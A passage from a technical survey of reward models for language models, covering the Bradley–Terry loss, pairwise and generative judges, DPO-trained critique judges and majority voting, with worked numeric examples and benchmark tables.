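which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. The constant $b$ cancels in the subtraction, so this loss can never train it.

Assuming independent judgements, minimising the average loss finds the parameters that make the whole set of labels most probable. Lambert stresses that this differs from maximising the average probability of the labels. For example, suppose one model gives two labels probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, while another gives both 0.5. The average probability is 0.5 in each case, but the average loss is 2.31 for the first model and 0.69 for the second, because the logarithm heavily penalises confident mistakes.

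### The wine-stain responses, with numbers

Suppose a partly trained reward model scores the three responses 1.2 for A, 0.4 for B and −0.5 for C. The table shows the result for several possible labels. The last column is the probability the model gave to the wrong answer, which also determines how strongly the label changes the scores.

| Label | Score difference | Probability of the label | Loss | One minus the probability |
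|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| B over C | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| A over C | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| B over A | −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| C over A | −1.7 | 0.15 | 1.87 | 0.85 |

Suppose the model scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.4. The difference is $1.2 - 0.4 = 0.8$, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$. If the annotator does prefer A, the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If the annotator prefers B, which has a predicted probability of 0.31, the loss is $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$.

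Training changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which the gradient determines. With $\Delta$ again standing for the score difference, the derivative of $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ is $-(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x, y_c) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x, y_r)\big).$$

A training step therefore tends to raise the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, by an amount that depends on the factor $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$. This factor is 0.31 for the label "A over B" and 0.69 for the reversed label. Pairs that the model confidently ranks the wrong way round contribute most to training, while pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing.

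If two responses are nearly identical, a change in the parameters moves their scores almost equally, so the second bracket is close to zero. Such a pair has little effect even when the model gets it wrong.

The loss does not distinguish difficult pairs from mislabelled ones. If a model correctly scores one response five points above another, the gradient is multiplied by 0.007 when the label is correct and by 0.993 when it is wrong, so one wrong label affects the scores as much as about 150 correct ones. This limits how far apart the scores can move. If 10% of the labels on a certain kind of pair are wrong, the gradients from correct and wrong labels cancel at a lead of $\log 9$, or about 2.2, where the predicted probability is 90%. Mislabelled pairs would do more damage if a cumulative normal curve replaced the sigmoid, because the gradient would keep growing with the size of the apparent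 error, whereas the sigmoid's factor never exceeds 1.

If the labels are perfectly consistent, there is no such balance, and wider leads always lower the loss a little more. Lambert notes that developers usually train reward models for only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

### Scores from different prompts

The loss uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, so it leaves part of each score undetermined. Take any function $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response, and define new scores $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$. For any two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the prompt,

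$$\begin{aligned} r'(x, y_1) - r'(x, y_2) &= r(x, y_1) + c(x) - r(x, y_2) - c(x) \\ &= r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2). \end{aligned}$$

The differences are the same, so every predicted probability and every loss is the same too.

Thurstone noted that the zero point of his scale was arbitrary, but he had only one for a whole experiment, while a reward model has one for every prompt. Bradley's chapter helps explain the difference. It requires an experiment to be connected, meaning that no group of items is cut off from all comparisons with the rest. A dataset that compares only responses to the same prompt doesn't meet this requirement, because each prompt's responses are cut off from all the others.

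A neural network assigns definite scores on every island, but the offsets between islands come from its starting point and the course of training. No label compares responses on different islands, so these offsets are untested, though they may look reasonable because the islands share parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effects in use. A calibrated model's 70% predictions match the labels about 70% of the time.

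The offset is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect how those responses rank or how two policies' average scores compare on the same set of prompts. But if someone filters a dataset by keeping every response that scores above 1, the offsets may determine which topics remain. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all of InstructGPT's reward scores by a constant so that the labellers' own answers averaged zero, but a single constant cannot correct a separate offset for each prompt.

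Adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, but multiplying the scores changes them. Doubling all three wine-stain scores keeps their order but raises the probability that A is preferred to B from 0.69 to 0.83. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scale of the scores therefore reflects how consistently annotators choose.

### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss recovers differences in true reward. However, they argue that this is more than most uses require. For example, if a developer generates many responses and keeps the best, the scores only need to put them in the right order.

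They call a learned reward $\hat{r}$ order-consistent with the true reward $r$ if, for any two prompt–response pairs with different true rewards,

$$\big(\hat{r}(x_1, y_1) - \hat{r}(x_2, y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1, y_1) - r(x_2, y_2)\big) > 0.$$

The response with the higher true reward must also have the higher learned reward, so the learned scores can be any increasing function of the true ones. The assumption about annotators is also weaker. They need only be more likely to choose correctly as the true difference grows, and that probability doesn't have to follow a sigmoid or any other particular curve.

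Sun and colleagues also prove that a model whose order agrees with the labels will tend to agree with the true order, but the guarantee is weak. Even if the model matches 99% of the labels, the most the theorem can guarantee is that it matches the true order on 60% of pairs. The reward models for InstructGPT matched about 72% of human labels, which is too low for the theorem to apply. The argument for order consistency therefore depends more on the experiments than on this proof.

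Reinforcement learning works with average rewards, so the distances between scores can also change its outcome, even when the order of the responses stays the same. Suppose responses A, B and C have scores of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5. One policy always gives B, while another gives A half the time and C half the time. Their average rewards are 0.40 and 0.35, so the first policy is better. Replacing each score with its exponential keeps the order of the responses but changes the averages to 1.49 and 1.96, so the second policy is better.

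#### A classifier in place of Bradley–Terry

If only the order of the responses matters, a simpler method might be enough. Sun and colleagues split each pair into two training examples, labelling the chosen response 1 and the rejected response 0. An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from each response alone. The reward is the classifier's logit, its output before conversion to a probability. Developers can use almost any classification method, including decision trees, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss needs a model that can be trained on the difference between two scores.

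Across all three wine-stain pairs, A is labelled 1 twice, B is labelled 1 once and 0 once, and C is labelled 0 twice, so the classifier should learn the right order. In effect, it estimates how often a response beats a typical opponent, so its scores depend on which opponents are in the dataset. A good response paired only with excellent ones receives the same label as a bad response.

The classifier's scores cannot shift arbitrarily from prompt to prompt, but they still do not measure absolute quality. Each pair has one winner and one loser, so the average label for every prompt is one half. If all the responses to one prompt are excellent and all those to another are poor, the classifier learns to rate about half of each group as winners.

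#### The experiments

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 experimental setups. They generated responses with three language models of between 2 and 8 billion parameters, each with and without extra fine-tuning. The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They also varied the number of labels, the share of wrong labels and how they chose pairs. The reward models were small neural networks or sets of decision trees, rather than full language models, and took a numerical summary of each text as input.

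The researchers labelled these pairs with an existing reward model instead of human judges, and treated its scores as the true quality. They then added errors to the labels at rates of about 5% to 38%. For the main test, each new reward model chose one of 500 responses to a prompt as the best, and the existing model scored that choice.

The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models, and their performance fell less as label errors increased. However, the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With the error level held constant, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels.

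These results are surprising because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with rescaled scores. They chose the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true difference in reward and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the annotators' reliability. False assumptions about annotators therefore cannot explain why the classifiers did better. The classifiers may have made better use of limited, noisy data.

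For the same reason, the experiments cannot show whether real people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. They also don't show that a classifier would do better if developers trained a whole language model with each loss. Human annotators probably mislabel more than 10% of pairs, which would favour the classifier if the results carried over. Checking whether they do would require testing full-sized reward models on human labels.

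#### Comparisons across prompts

Neither loss requires both responses in a pair to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues got better reward models by pairing responses to different prompts, such as an answer about laundry and an answer about taxes. The benefit was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. Annotators make many mistakes when comparing two answers to the same question because the answers are often about equally good. Answers to different questions tend to differ more in quality.

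Comparing responses to different prompts would also connect the islands, so the data would provide some support for the offsets between prompts. But it is unclear how well people could make these comparisons. If asked whether a stain-removal tip is better than an explanation of tax deductions, they may judge which topic is more useful. The simulated annotator did not have this difficulty because it already had a score for every response. If it was trained on same-prompt pairs, though, its comparisons across prompts would depend partly on arbitrary offsets. The improvement in the test with 500 responses is better evidence, because that test only ranks responses to the same prompt.

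Pairs that differ greatly in quality get more reliable labels, but Sun and colleagues' theory favours pairs that are fairly close in reward. When one response wins almost every time, the labels give little information about how much better it is. A dataset meant only for ranking can therefore include more lopsided pairs than one meant to recover the distances between scores.

### Scores as probability distributions

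The Bradley–Terry model gives each response one number, even if its quality is uncertain. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead gives each response a probability distribution over possible scores. A response is preferred when a random draw from its distribution is higher than a draw from the other's. If the chosen and rejected responses have score densities $p_c$ and $p_r$ on a range from $a$ to $b$, then

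$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \int_a^b p_c(s) \left( \int_a^{s} p_r(t)\,dt \right) ds.$$

For each possible score $s$ of the chosen response, the inner integral is the probability that the rejected response scores lower. The outer integral averages this probability over $s$.

The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every distribution has the same Gumbel shape and only its location changes. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values, such as the highest flood in a year. When its location is $r$, the probability of a score below $s$ is $\exp(-e^{-(s - r)})$. Letting the range cover the whole number line and substituting $u = e^{-s}$, the double integral becomes

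$$\int_0^\infty e^{r_c}\, e^{-u\,(e^{r_c} + e^{r_r})}\,du = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c} + e^{r_r}} = \sigma(r_c - r_r),$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The mathematical link is not new, and Hamilton and colleagues trace it to work in the 1960s. What the 2026 paper adds is a reward model that learns the shape of each distribution instead of assuming it.

In general, the integral has no simple solution, so the paper replaces the continuous scores with a short list of whole-number ratings, and the integrals become sums. The language model's ordinary output layer gives a probability for each rating. Suppose the ratings run from 1 to 3, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for response A and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for response B. A gets the higher rating with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.53$, B gets the higher rating with probability 0.14, and the two tie with probability 0.33.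 The paper calls this an ordinal probabilistic reward model, because the ratings have an order but no assumed distances between them.

A wide distribution can indicate that the model is uncertain. The paper also argues that a distribution with two peaks can represent disagreement between annotators. It does so only partly, because the formula draws the two scores independently. If the annotators who like long answers also dislike short ones, the scores of a long and a short answer are correlated, and separate distributions don't capture that correlation.

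Preference labels alone do not make fixed ratings comparable across prompts, because training on them pushes the chosen response towards the highest rating and the rejected one towards the lowest, even if both are poor. The paper therefore adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for some responses and trains the model to place each response in the matching part of the scale. These labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by less than one percentage point in either direction, so their main benefit is that they tie the ratings to absolute quality.

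### Bradley–Terry in late 2026

Despite these alternatives, the original loss remains in wide use. In the November 2026 edition, Lambert still describes the Bradley–Terry reward model as the most common kind. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this loss to train a model that judges research proposals, each containing a title, a research question, motivations, a method and an experiment plan. They drew part of their test set from papers released between January 2025 and July 2026.

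In one study on research proposals, researchers built 19,670 preference pairs from peer reviews, citation counts and artificial examples, some of which they made by weakening one aspect of a proposal. They then trained two language models of about 8 billion parameters for one pass through the data, using the same loss as InstructGPT. Both models outperformed all 23 existing systems in the comparison, including much larger language models acting as judges. This is good evidence that the method still works on a difficult task, but it isn't evidence that the loss is better than its alternatives, because most of the competing systems had no training on research proposals.

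In the peer-review part of their test set, Xin and colleagues compare proposals only within the same conference and research area. If the training pairs follow the same rule, the labels do not directly determine the offset between scores in different areas, so they do not directly support comparing the score of a computer vision proposal with the score of a learning theory proposal.

Separate scores are much more practical for choosing among proposals on one topic. Ranking 100 proposals takes 100 runs of the model, whereas a model that reads two proposals at a time would need 4,950 runs to compare every pair.

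## Judging both responses in one input

A scalar reward model scores the two responses separately and compares only the scores. This works well when one response is plainly better. But suppose someone copies response A to the wine-stain question and changes "Keep it out of the dryer" to "Keep it in the dryer". The two texts share almost every word, so their scores will probably be close, even though the copy gives bad advice. A pairwise model can compare the differing words directly, because its input contains the prompt and both responses.

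### PairRanker

In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) built a system that sends each prompt to 11 open-source language models and picks the best answer. No model was reliably best. Vicuna came first most often, but on only 21% of prompts. Jiang and colleagues argue that answers from capable models often differ only slightly, and that even people struggle to judge such answers without comparing them directly.

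Their pairwise model, PairRanker, uses DeBERTa, a 400-million-parameter language model that encodes text instead of generating it. The input is a single sequence containing the prompt, the first candidate and the second candidate, each preceded by a special marker token. A mechanism called attention updates each token's representation using the other tokens in the sequence. The word "in" from one laundry answer can therefore affect how the network represents "out of" in the other, which is impossible when a model processes the answers separately.

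After the last layer, the representation at each candidate's marker summarises that candidate in the context of the prompt and its rival. A small added network combines this summary with the prompt's and outputs a score. For candidates $i$ and $j$, the two scores are $s^i_{(i,j)}$ and $s^j_{(i,j)}$, and the model's preference for $i$ is their difference:

$$s_{ij} = s^i_{(i,j)} - s^j_{(i,j)}.$$

This resembles the Bradley–Terry score difference, except that candidate $i$ may get a different score when it is compared with a different response. A pairwise model can therefore represent circular preferences, but it can also produce cycles that no annotator holds.

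The loss in the paper contains only the winner's score. Taken literally, it could fall to zero if the model gave every candidate a high score. Jiang and colleagues describe the task as classification, so they presumably also lower the loser's score, as the usual classification loss does.

The network also encodes each token's position, so swapping the candidates can change the result. To reduce this effect, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the candidates within each training pair. At test time, they ran every pair in both orders.

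Jiang and colleagues assembled the MixInstruct dataset, which has 100,000 training prompts, each with a reference answer. The training labels came from BARTScore, an automatic measure of how closely a text matches the reference, rather than from people. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score counted as the preferred one. Five pairs per prompt were enough for decent results.

For the test, ChatGPT was given the reference answer and compared all 55 pairs of the 11 answers to each of 5,000 new prompts. Counting each answer's wins gave its rank, with 1 as the best.

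| Method | Reads | Average rank of its chosen answer | Correlation with ChatGPT's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Nothing | 6.14 | 0.00 |
| Always Open Assistant, the best single model | Nothing | 3.90 | – |
| SummaReranker | One answer | 3.66 | 0.41 |
| SimCLS | One answer | 3.50 | 0.40 |
| PairRanker | Two answers | 3.20 | 0.47 |

SimCLS's choices scored slightly higher than PairRanker's on BERTScore, another measure of similarity to the reference, and SummaReranker's choices matched or beat Vicuna's answers slightly more often than PairRanker's did. The comparison is a weak test of reading both responses together, because the other rankers differ from PairRanker in more than this. SimCLS, for example, encodes the prompt and the answer separately and measures the angle between the two encodings. Jiang and colleagues did not test a reward model like InstructGPT's.

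For a cleaner comparison, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, trained two models from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the same preference pairs. The first took one response at a time and output a number for it, and the second took both responses together and output one number for the pair. Taking both together made no real difference to accuracy, which was 69.4% for the first model and 69.2% for the second on creative writing, 84.8% and 84.6% on mathematics, and 69.4% and 69.6% on code.

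These results suggest that putting both responses in the input is not enough by itself to make a larger model more accurate. They don't rule out PairRanker's advantage on its own task, where 11 models answer the same prompt and many of the answers are close.

### A judge that answers with a letter

A general-purpose language model can also compare two responses without an added scoring layer, by writing which one is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a prompt template for this that researchers still adapt. The template instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must first compare the answers in a short explanation, without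 being influenced by their order, their length or the assistants' names. It then gives its verdict as A, B, or C for a tie. The double brackets help a program find the verdict, since the explanation may contain the same letters. The question and the two answers come after the instructions, with lines marking the start and end of each answer.

To test this judge, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots' answers to 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 judged the same pairs in both orders, and an answer won only if GPT-4 chose it both times. On first-turn answers, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4's rate can be the higher of the two because, as with the InstructGPT labels, the ceiling on accuracy can be above the rate at which humans agree, here up to about 89%.

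The 85% figure leaves out many of the harder cases because it covers only the 859 of 1,343 comparisons in which GPT-4 and the person both picked a clear winner. When ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the responses are included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time. People agreed with each other 63% of the time, and random guessing would give 33%. Agreement also rose with the gap in strength between the chatbots, from about 70% when they were similar to close to 100% when one was much stronger.

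Zheng and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to mark each answer separately from 1 to 10, then compared the marks. When both GPT-4 and people picked a winner, this method agreed with people as often as the pairwise method did. But both picked a winner in only 58% of comparisons, compared with 64% for the pairwise method, and agreement including ties fell to 60%. Two similar answers can easily both get an 8. This is modest evidence that a judge separates close answers better when it sees them together.

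Candidate answers can also mislead a judge. In one test problem, GPT-4 correctly calculated that a customer's books cost $280 in total when given only the question. When asked to judge two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it added 100, 90 and 90 and got 295. Across ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced this to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate conversation and including that solution in the judging prompt reduced it to 3.

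Versions of the template are still in use. Lambert reprinted it in November 2026 as his example of a judge prompt, and the RM-OPD prompt from the same year also asks for an impartial judge whose response ends with a letter. *JudgeBench* (2024) covers two variants, one that asks for a choice without an explanation and one that has the model write its own answer before it analyses the candidates. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 as a pairwise judge of differently trained models, with the same three outcomes (A wins, B wins or a tie).

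### Training on the letter

A prompted judge has instructions but no examples of what a particular group of annotators prefers. On Ye and colleagues' creative-writing data, GPT-4o matched only 55.6% of the labels, while the far smaller scalar model trained on similar labels matched 69.4%. Smaller judges can do even worse without training. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer with only a letter, and it matched 52% of UltraFeedback's labels, barely above chance.

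The remedy is to fine-tune the judge on preference pairs. The input contains the instructions, the prompt and both responses, and the target is the correct letter. For a label $l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(l \mid x, y_a, y_b).$$

This is the ordinary loss for training a language model, applied to a single token, and it doesn't require a pair of responses. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) uses next-token prediction in the same way to train models that check solutions to reasoning problems.

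The loss is closer to the Bradley–Terry loss than it looks. Let $h$ be the hidden state at the end of the input. The language model's output layer has a weight vector for every token in its vocabulary, including $u_A$ for "A" and $u_B$ for "B". Multiplying these by $h$ gives the two logits $z_A$ and $z_B$, and the softmax function turns the logits of all the tokens into probabilities. If the label is A, the loss splits into two parts:

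$$-\log p_A = -\log \sigma(z_A - z_B) \;-\; \log(p_A + p_B).$$

The first part is the Bradley–Terry loss with $z_A - z_B$ as the score difference. The second part trains the model to answer with one of the two letters instead of another token, and becomes negligible once the model has learned the format.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.66 to the letter A, 0.30 to B and 0.04 to all other tokens combined. A's share of the two letters' total probability is $0.66/0.96 = 0.69$. The first part of the loss is 0.37, the same as for the scalar model in the earlier wine-stain example, and the second part adds 0.04.

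| | Bradley–Terry reward model | Label-token model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The prompt with one response, twice | The prompt with both responses, once |
| Difference $\Delta$ | $w^\top\big(h(x, y_a) - h(x, y_b)\big)$ | $(u_A - u_B)^\top h(x, y_a, y_b)$ |
| Loss if A is preferred | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | $-\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log(p_A + p_B)$ |
| New parameters | The weights $w$ | None |
| Swapping the responses | Always reverses the sign of $\Delta$ | May not reverse it |

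The Bradley–Terry model applies one weight vector to two hidden states, while the label-token model applies two weight vectors to one hidden state. In both, the factor $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$ scales each training step, so a wrong label can cause a large step in the wrong direction when the model confidently disagrees with it.

Mahan and colleagues point out that a label-token model does not need the Bradley–Terry assumptions about how people choose. Its $\Delta$ can be any function of the prompt and the pair, so $\sigma(\Delta)$ can represent any preference probability.

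Developers can use the letter's probability as a measure of confidence, but a model that sees only one label per pair may become overconfident. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, counter this with label smoothing, which moves a small share $\varepsilon$ of the target from the correct letter to the other one. Leaving aside tokens other than A and B, the loss becomes

$$\begin{aligned} &-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta) \\ &\qquad = -\log\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\Delta, \end{aligned}$$

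because $\log\sigma(-\Delta) = \log\sigma(\Delta) - \Delta$. The result is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on wide gaps. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the value they used, the loss is lowest at a probability of 90%, or a gap of about 2.2. A scalar model stops at the same gap when 10% of its labels are wrong, so smoothing amounts to telling the model to expect that many errors.

### Writing reasons before the verdict

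A model that must answer with one letter has to do the whole comparison in a single pass through its layers. If it writes a critique first, it can work through the responses one point at a time and use what it has written. This can help a lot even without training. The Llama model that matched 52% of UltraFeedback's labels when it gave only a letter matched 68% after writing out its reasoning, although the second figure also includes majority voting, explained later in this section.

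*Think-RM* (2025) describes such a judge as sampling a pair $(R, s)$, where $R$ is the reasoning and $s$ is the verdict. The verdict can be a choice between the two responses or a rating on the −3 to 3 scale used in HelpSteer2-Preference.

Preference datasets usually contain labels but no critiques for such a judge to imitate. To train a judge without example critiques, Mahan and colleagues adapted an earlier method, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). The judge writes a critique and a verdict for each training pair, the developers keep the critiques whose verdict matches the label, and the judge trains on those. The process repeats with the improved judge and new pairs.

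Training a judge to imitate successful critiques sometimes barely improved its accuracy. After this training, Mahan and colleagues' judge matched 67.4% of UltraFeedback's held-out labels, no better than before. But the same method raised accuracy from 68.8% to 80.1% on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems. Ye and colleagues trained a similar judge, Con-J, and imitation alone added only about one or two percentage points on each of their three datasets.

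They suggest this happens because critiques with opposite verdicts can be worded almost identically. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" and "answer 2 has logical errors, so answer 1 is better" can both be correct for different pairs. A model that imitates both mostly learns the wording they share, and the few words that decide the verdict are a small part of what it has to predict.

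Both teams got better results by also using the failed critiques. They paired a critique that reached the right verdict, $j^+$, with one that did not, $j^-$, and trained on the contrast with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(j^+)}{\pi_0(j^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(j^-)}{\pi_0(j^-)}\right),$$

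where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of the text under the judge, $\pi_0$ its probability under a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ a constant. The loss has the Bradley–Terry form again. Each text's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable it has become since training began. (Reinforcement learning, which the next section covers, rewards the judge directly for each correct verdict.)

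If a judge always reaches the same verdict on a pair, DPO has no opposing critiques to learn from. Ye and colleagues sampled eight critiques per pair, and also told the model which answer was better, once truthfully and once falsely, to get a critique favouring each answer. Accuracy on creative writing fell from 72.4% to 61.3% without these hints, and to 54.6% without DPO.

Mahan and colleagues give an example in which DPO training changes the judge's choice. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response names a dolphin and a shark, and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge chooses the second response for its extra detail, while the DPO-trained judge chooses the first, citing the request for two species.

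Mahan and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge learned more from its own successful critiques than from those of GPT-4, a stronger model. Trained to imitate only GPT-4's critiques, it scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench. Imitating its own successful critiques gave 67.4% and 77.1%. They also showed a model the correct label and asked it to justify that label. Judges trained on these justifications did well on familiar data but poorly on RewardBench, where their scores fell with each round of training, from 75.8% to 69.5%. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the justifications differ too much from what the judge would write itself, so it can't produce similar ones for unfamiliar prompts.

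### Majority voting over verdicts

Because a language model draws its tokens at random, the same judge can write different critiques of the same pair and reach different verdicts. The probability that it chooses A is an average over all the critiques $e$ it might write:

$$p(A \mid x, y_a, y_b) = \sum_e p(e \mid x, y_a, y_b)\; p(A \mid x, y_a, y_b, e).$$

The letter's probability after a single critique is therefore a poor measure of confidence. If the judge writes that B's method would ruin the shirt, the letter A is almost certain to follow, even if half of the judge's other critiques would favour B. Sampling several critiques and counting their verdicts gives a better estimate. If 24 of 32 favour A, the majority verdict is A, with an estimated probability of 75% and a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

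Mahan and colleagues compared single verdicts from their DPO-trained judges with majority votes over 32 verdicts. The table gives the results after the third and final round of training.

| Training data | Test data | One critique | Majority of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 72.1% | 73.6% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| UltraInteract | Held-out UltraInteract | 85.6% | 90.2% |
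| UltraInteract | RewardBench | 74.4% | 79.2% |

Voting helped in every case, but far less than it would if the judge's mistakes were independent across critiques. If each critique independently had a 72% chance of being right on every pair, a majority vote over 32 critiques would be right about 99% of the time. The actual gain on UltraFeedback was 1.5 percentage points, so the judge must repeat most of its errors from critique to critique. Voting makes such errors more likely. For example, if a judge has a 40% chance of being right about a pair, the majority of three critiques is right only 35% of the time.

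Lambert notes that a common technique is to set the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next token. This makes ratings less variable, but it also makes voting over several critiques useless, because they would all be the same.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar data

Mahan and colleagues; Wang, Gan and colleagues; and Ye and colleagues all compared generative judges with scalar models built from the same base model and preference data. The first two teams tested the models on held-out pairs from the training source and on RewardBench, which comes from a different source. The table's last column gives majority-vote results for Mahan and colleagues' two judges, one trained on UltraFeedback and the other on UltraInteract, and single-verdict results for Con-J.

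| Training data | Test data | Scalar | Letter only | Critique, then verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 73–74% | 73–74% | 73.9% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Below 78.9% | 78.9% | 81.9% |
| UltraInteract | Same source | About 94% | – | 90.2% |
| UltraInteract | RewardBench, reasoning part | Below 50% | 70.8% | 87.2% |
| Unified-Feedback | Same source | 69.3% | 66.8% | – |
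| Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | 74.1% | 80.0% | – |
| Ye and colleagues' creative writing | Same source | 69.4% | – | 72.4% |
| Ye and colleagues' mathematics | Same source | 84.8% | – | 85.0% |
| Ye and colleagues' code | Same source | 69.4% | – | 70.1% |

Generative judges have no consistent advantage over scalar models on familiar data. They did worse than the scalar model on UltraInteract and Unified-Feedback, and Con-J's lead was statistically significant only on creative writing. On RewardBench, however, the generative judges did better in every comparison. The scalar model that scored about 94% on UltraInteract scored below 50% on RewardBench's reasoning problems. A score below chance suggests that the model had learned some feature that accompanied correct answers in its training data and wrong ones in the test.

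The letter-only models in the table also have the advantage on unfamiliar data, so written reasoning explains only part of it. In the UltraFeedback experiment, most of the further gain with critiques came from voting. The 81.9% in the table is for a majority vote over 32 critiques. A single critique from the same round of training scored 78.5%, slightly less than the letter-only model's 78.9%.

Keeping the language model's own output layer seems to help, as well as reading both responses together. Mahan and colleagues also trained a PairRanker-style model from the same Llama base. That model reads both responses but outputs scores, and the letter-only model beat it on RewardBench. A scalar model's scoring layer starts from random weights and learns everything from the preference data. The letters "A" and "B" already have weights learned from vast amounts of text, and the instructions describe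 in words what to compare. Ye and colleagues make a similar argument, but none of these studies changed only the output layer.

The GRAM experiments provide some support for it. Wang, Gan and colleagues first trained their model, without preference labels, to write both responses of a pair from the prompt alone. Fine-tuning on labels with smoothing then gave 85.1% on RewardBench, compared with 80.0% for the plain letter-only model. Smoothing without the first stage gave 80.7%, so most of the gain came from learning to write responses. The resulting model also needed few labels to adapt to a new task. With 3,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, it reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for a model trained on all 92,000.

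A scalar model can keep some of this language ability too. Adding a text-generation loss to the scalar model's training raised its RewardBench score from 74.1% to 77.4%, and its 72.7% on familiar data was the highest of all the models, including GRAM. But with a smaller 3-billion-parameter base model, the same change lowered both scores.

Ye and colleagues tested unfamiliar data in a more controlled way, by adding a misleading cue to the training data. They used mathematics pairs in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong. In some of the training pairs, they either lengthened the preferred answer with a rephrased copy of its content or gave the two answers different writing styles. They then reversed the cue in the test set, so that length or style pointed to the wrong answer. Con-J was less affected by the reversal than the scalar model. A version of Con-J that gave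 no reasons did significantly worse than the full version once the style cue was present in more than a fifth of the training pairs, or the length cue in more than a third.

However, the reasons made no difference on an ordinary test set without the planted cue. Ye and colleagues suggest that mathematical answers already contain step-by-step working, so the judge adds little by writing its own. Reasons may therefore matter most when the labels reflect something other than quality, which is hard to know in advance.

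### Accuracy and cost

Generative judges are not always more accurate than scalar reward models. Lambert still wrote in November 2026 that they "tend to be behind existing reward models" on tests designed for reward models. Similarly, scalar models trained and tested on the same kind of data judged research proposals better than every prompted language model in the comparison. A developer with many labels for a narrow task may do just as well with a scalar model, but the RewardBench results favour a generative judge when the prompts will be more varied than the training data.

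The methods differ much more in the computation they need than in accuracy. Suppose the prompt is 100 tokens long and each response is 300. A scalar model processes 800 tokens in two passes, and a letter-only judge processes 700 in one, plus the instructions. Both are fast because the network processes input tokens in parallel. A critique is slower because the model generates it one token at a time. A 200-token critique takes 200 steps, a majority vote over 32 critiques requires 6,400 generated tokens, and judging both orders doubles that to 12,800. A pairwise judge also has to run again each time a response is compared with a new one.

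On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, writing 32 critiques only brought the judge level with the scalar model.

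## Training a judge by reinforcement learning on the label

Imitation and DPO both need critiques generated and sorted in advance. In 2025, several teams used reinforcement learning instead. The judge reads a preference pair, writes its reasoning and a verdict, and receives a reward if the verdict matches the label. Chen and colleagues describe this as treating the reward model as if it were a policy.

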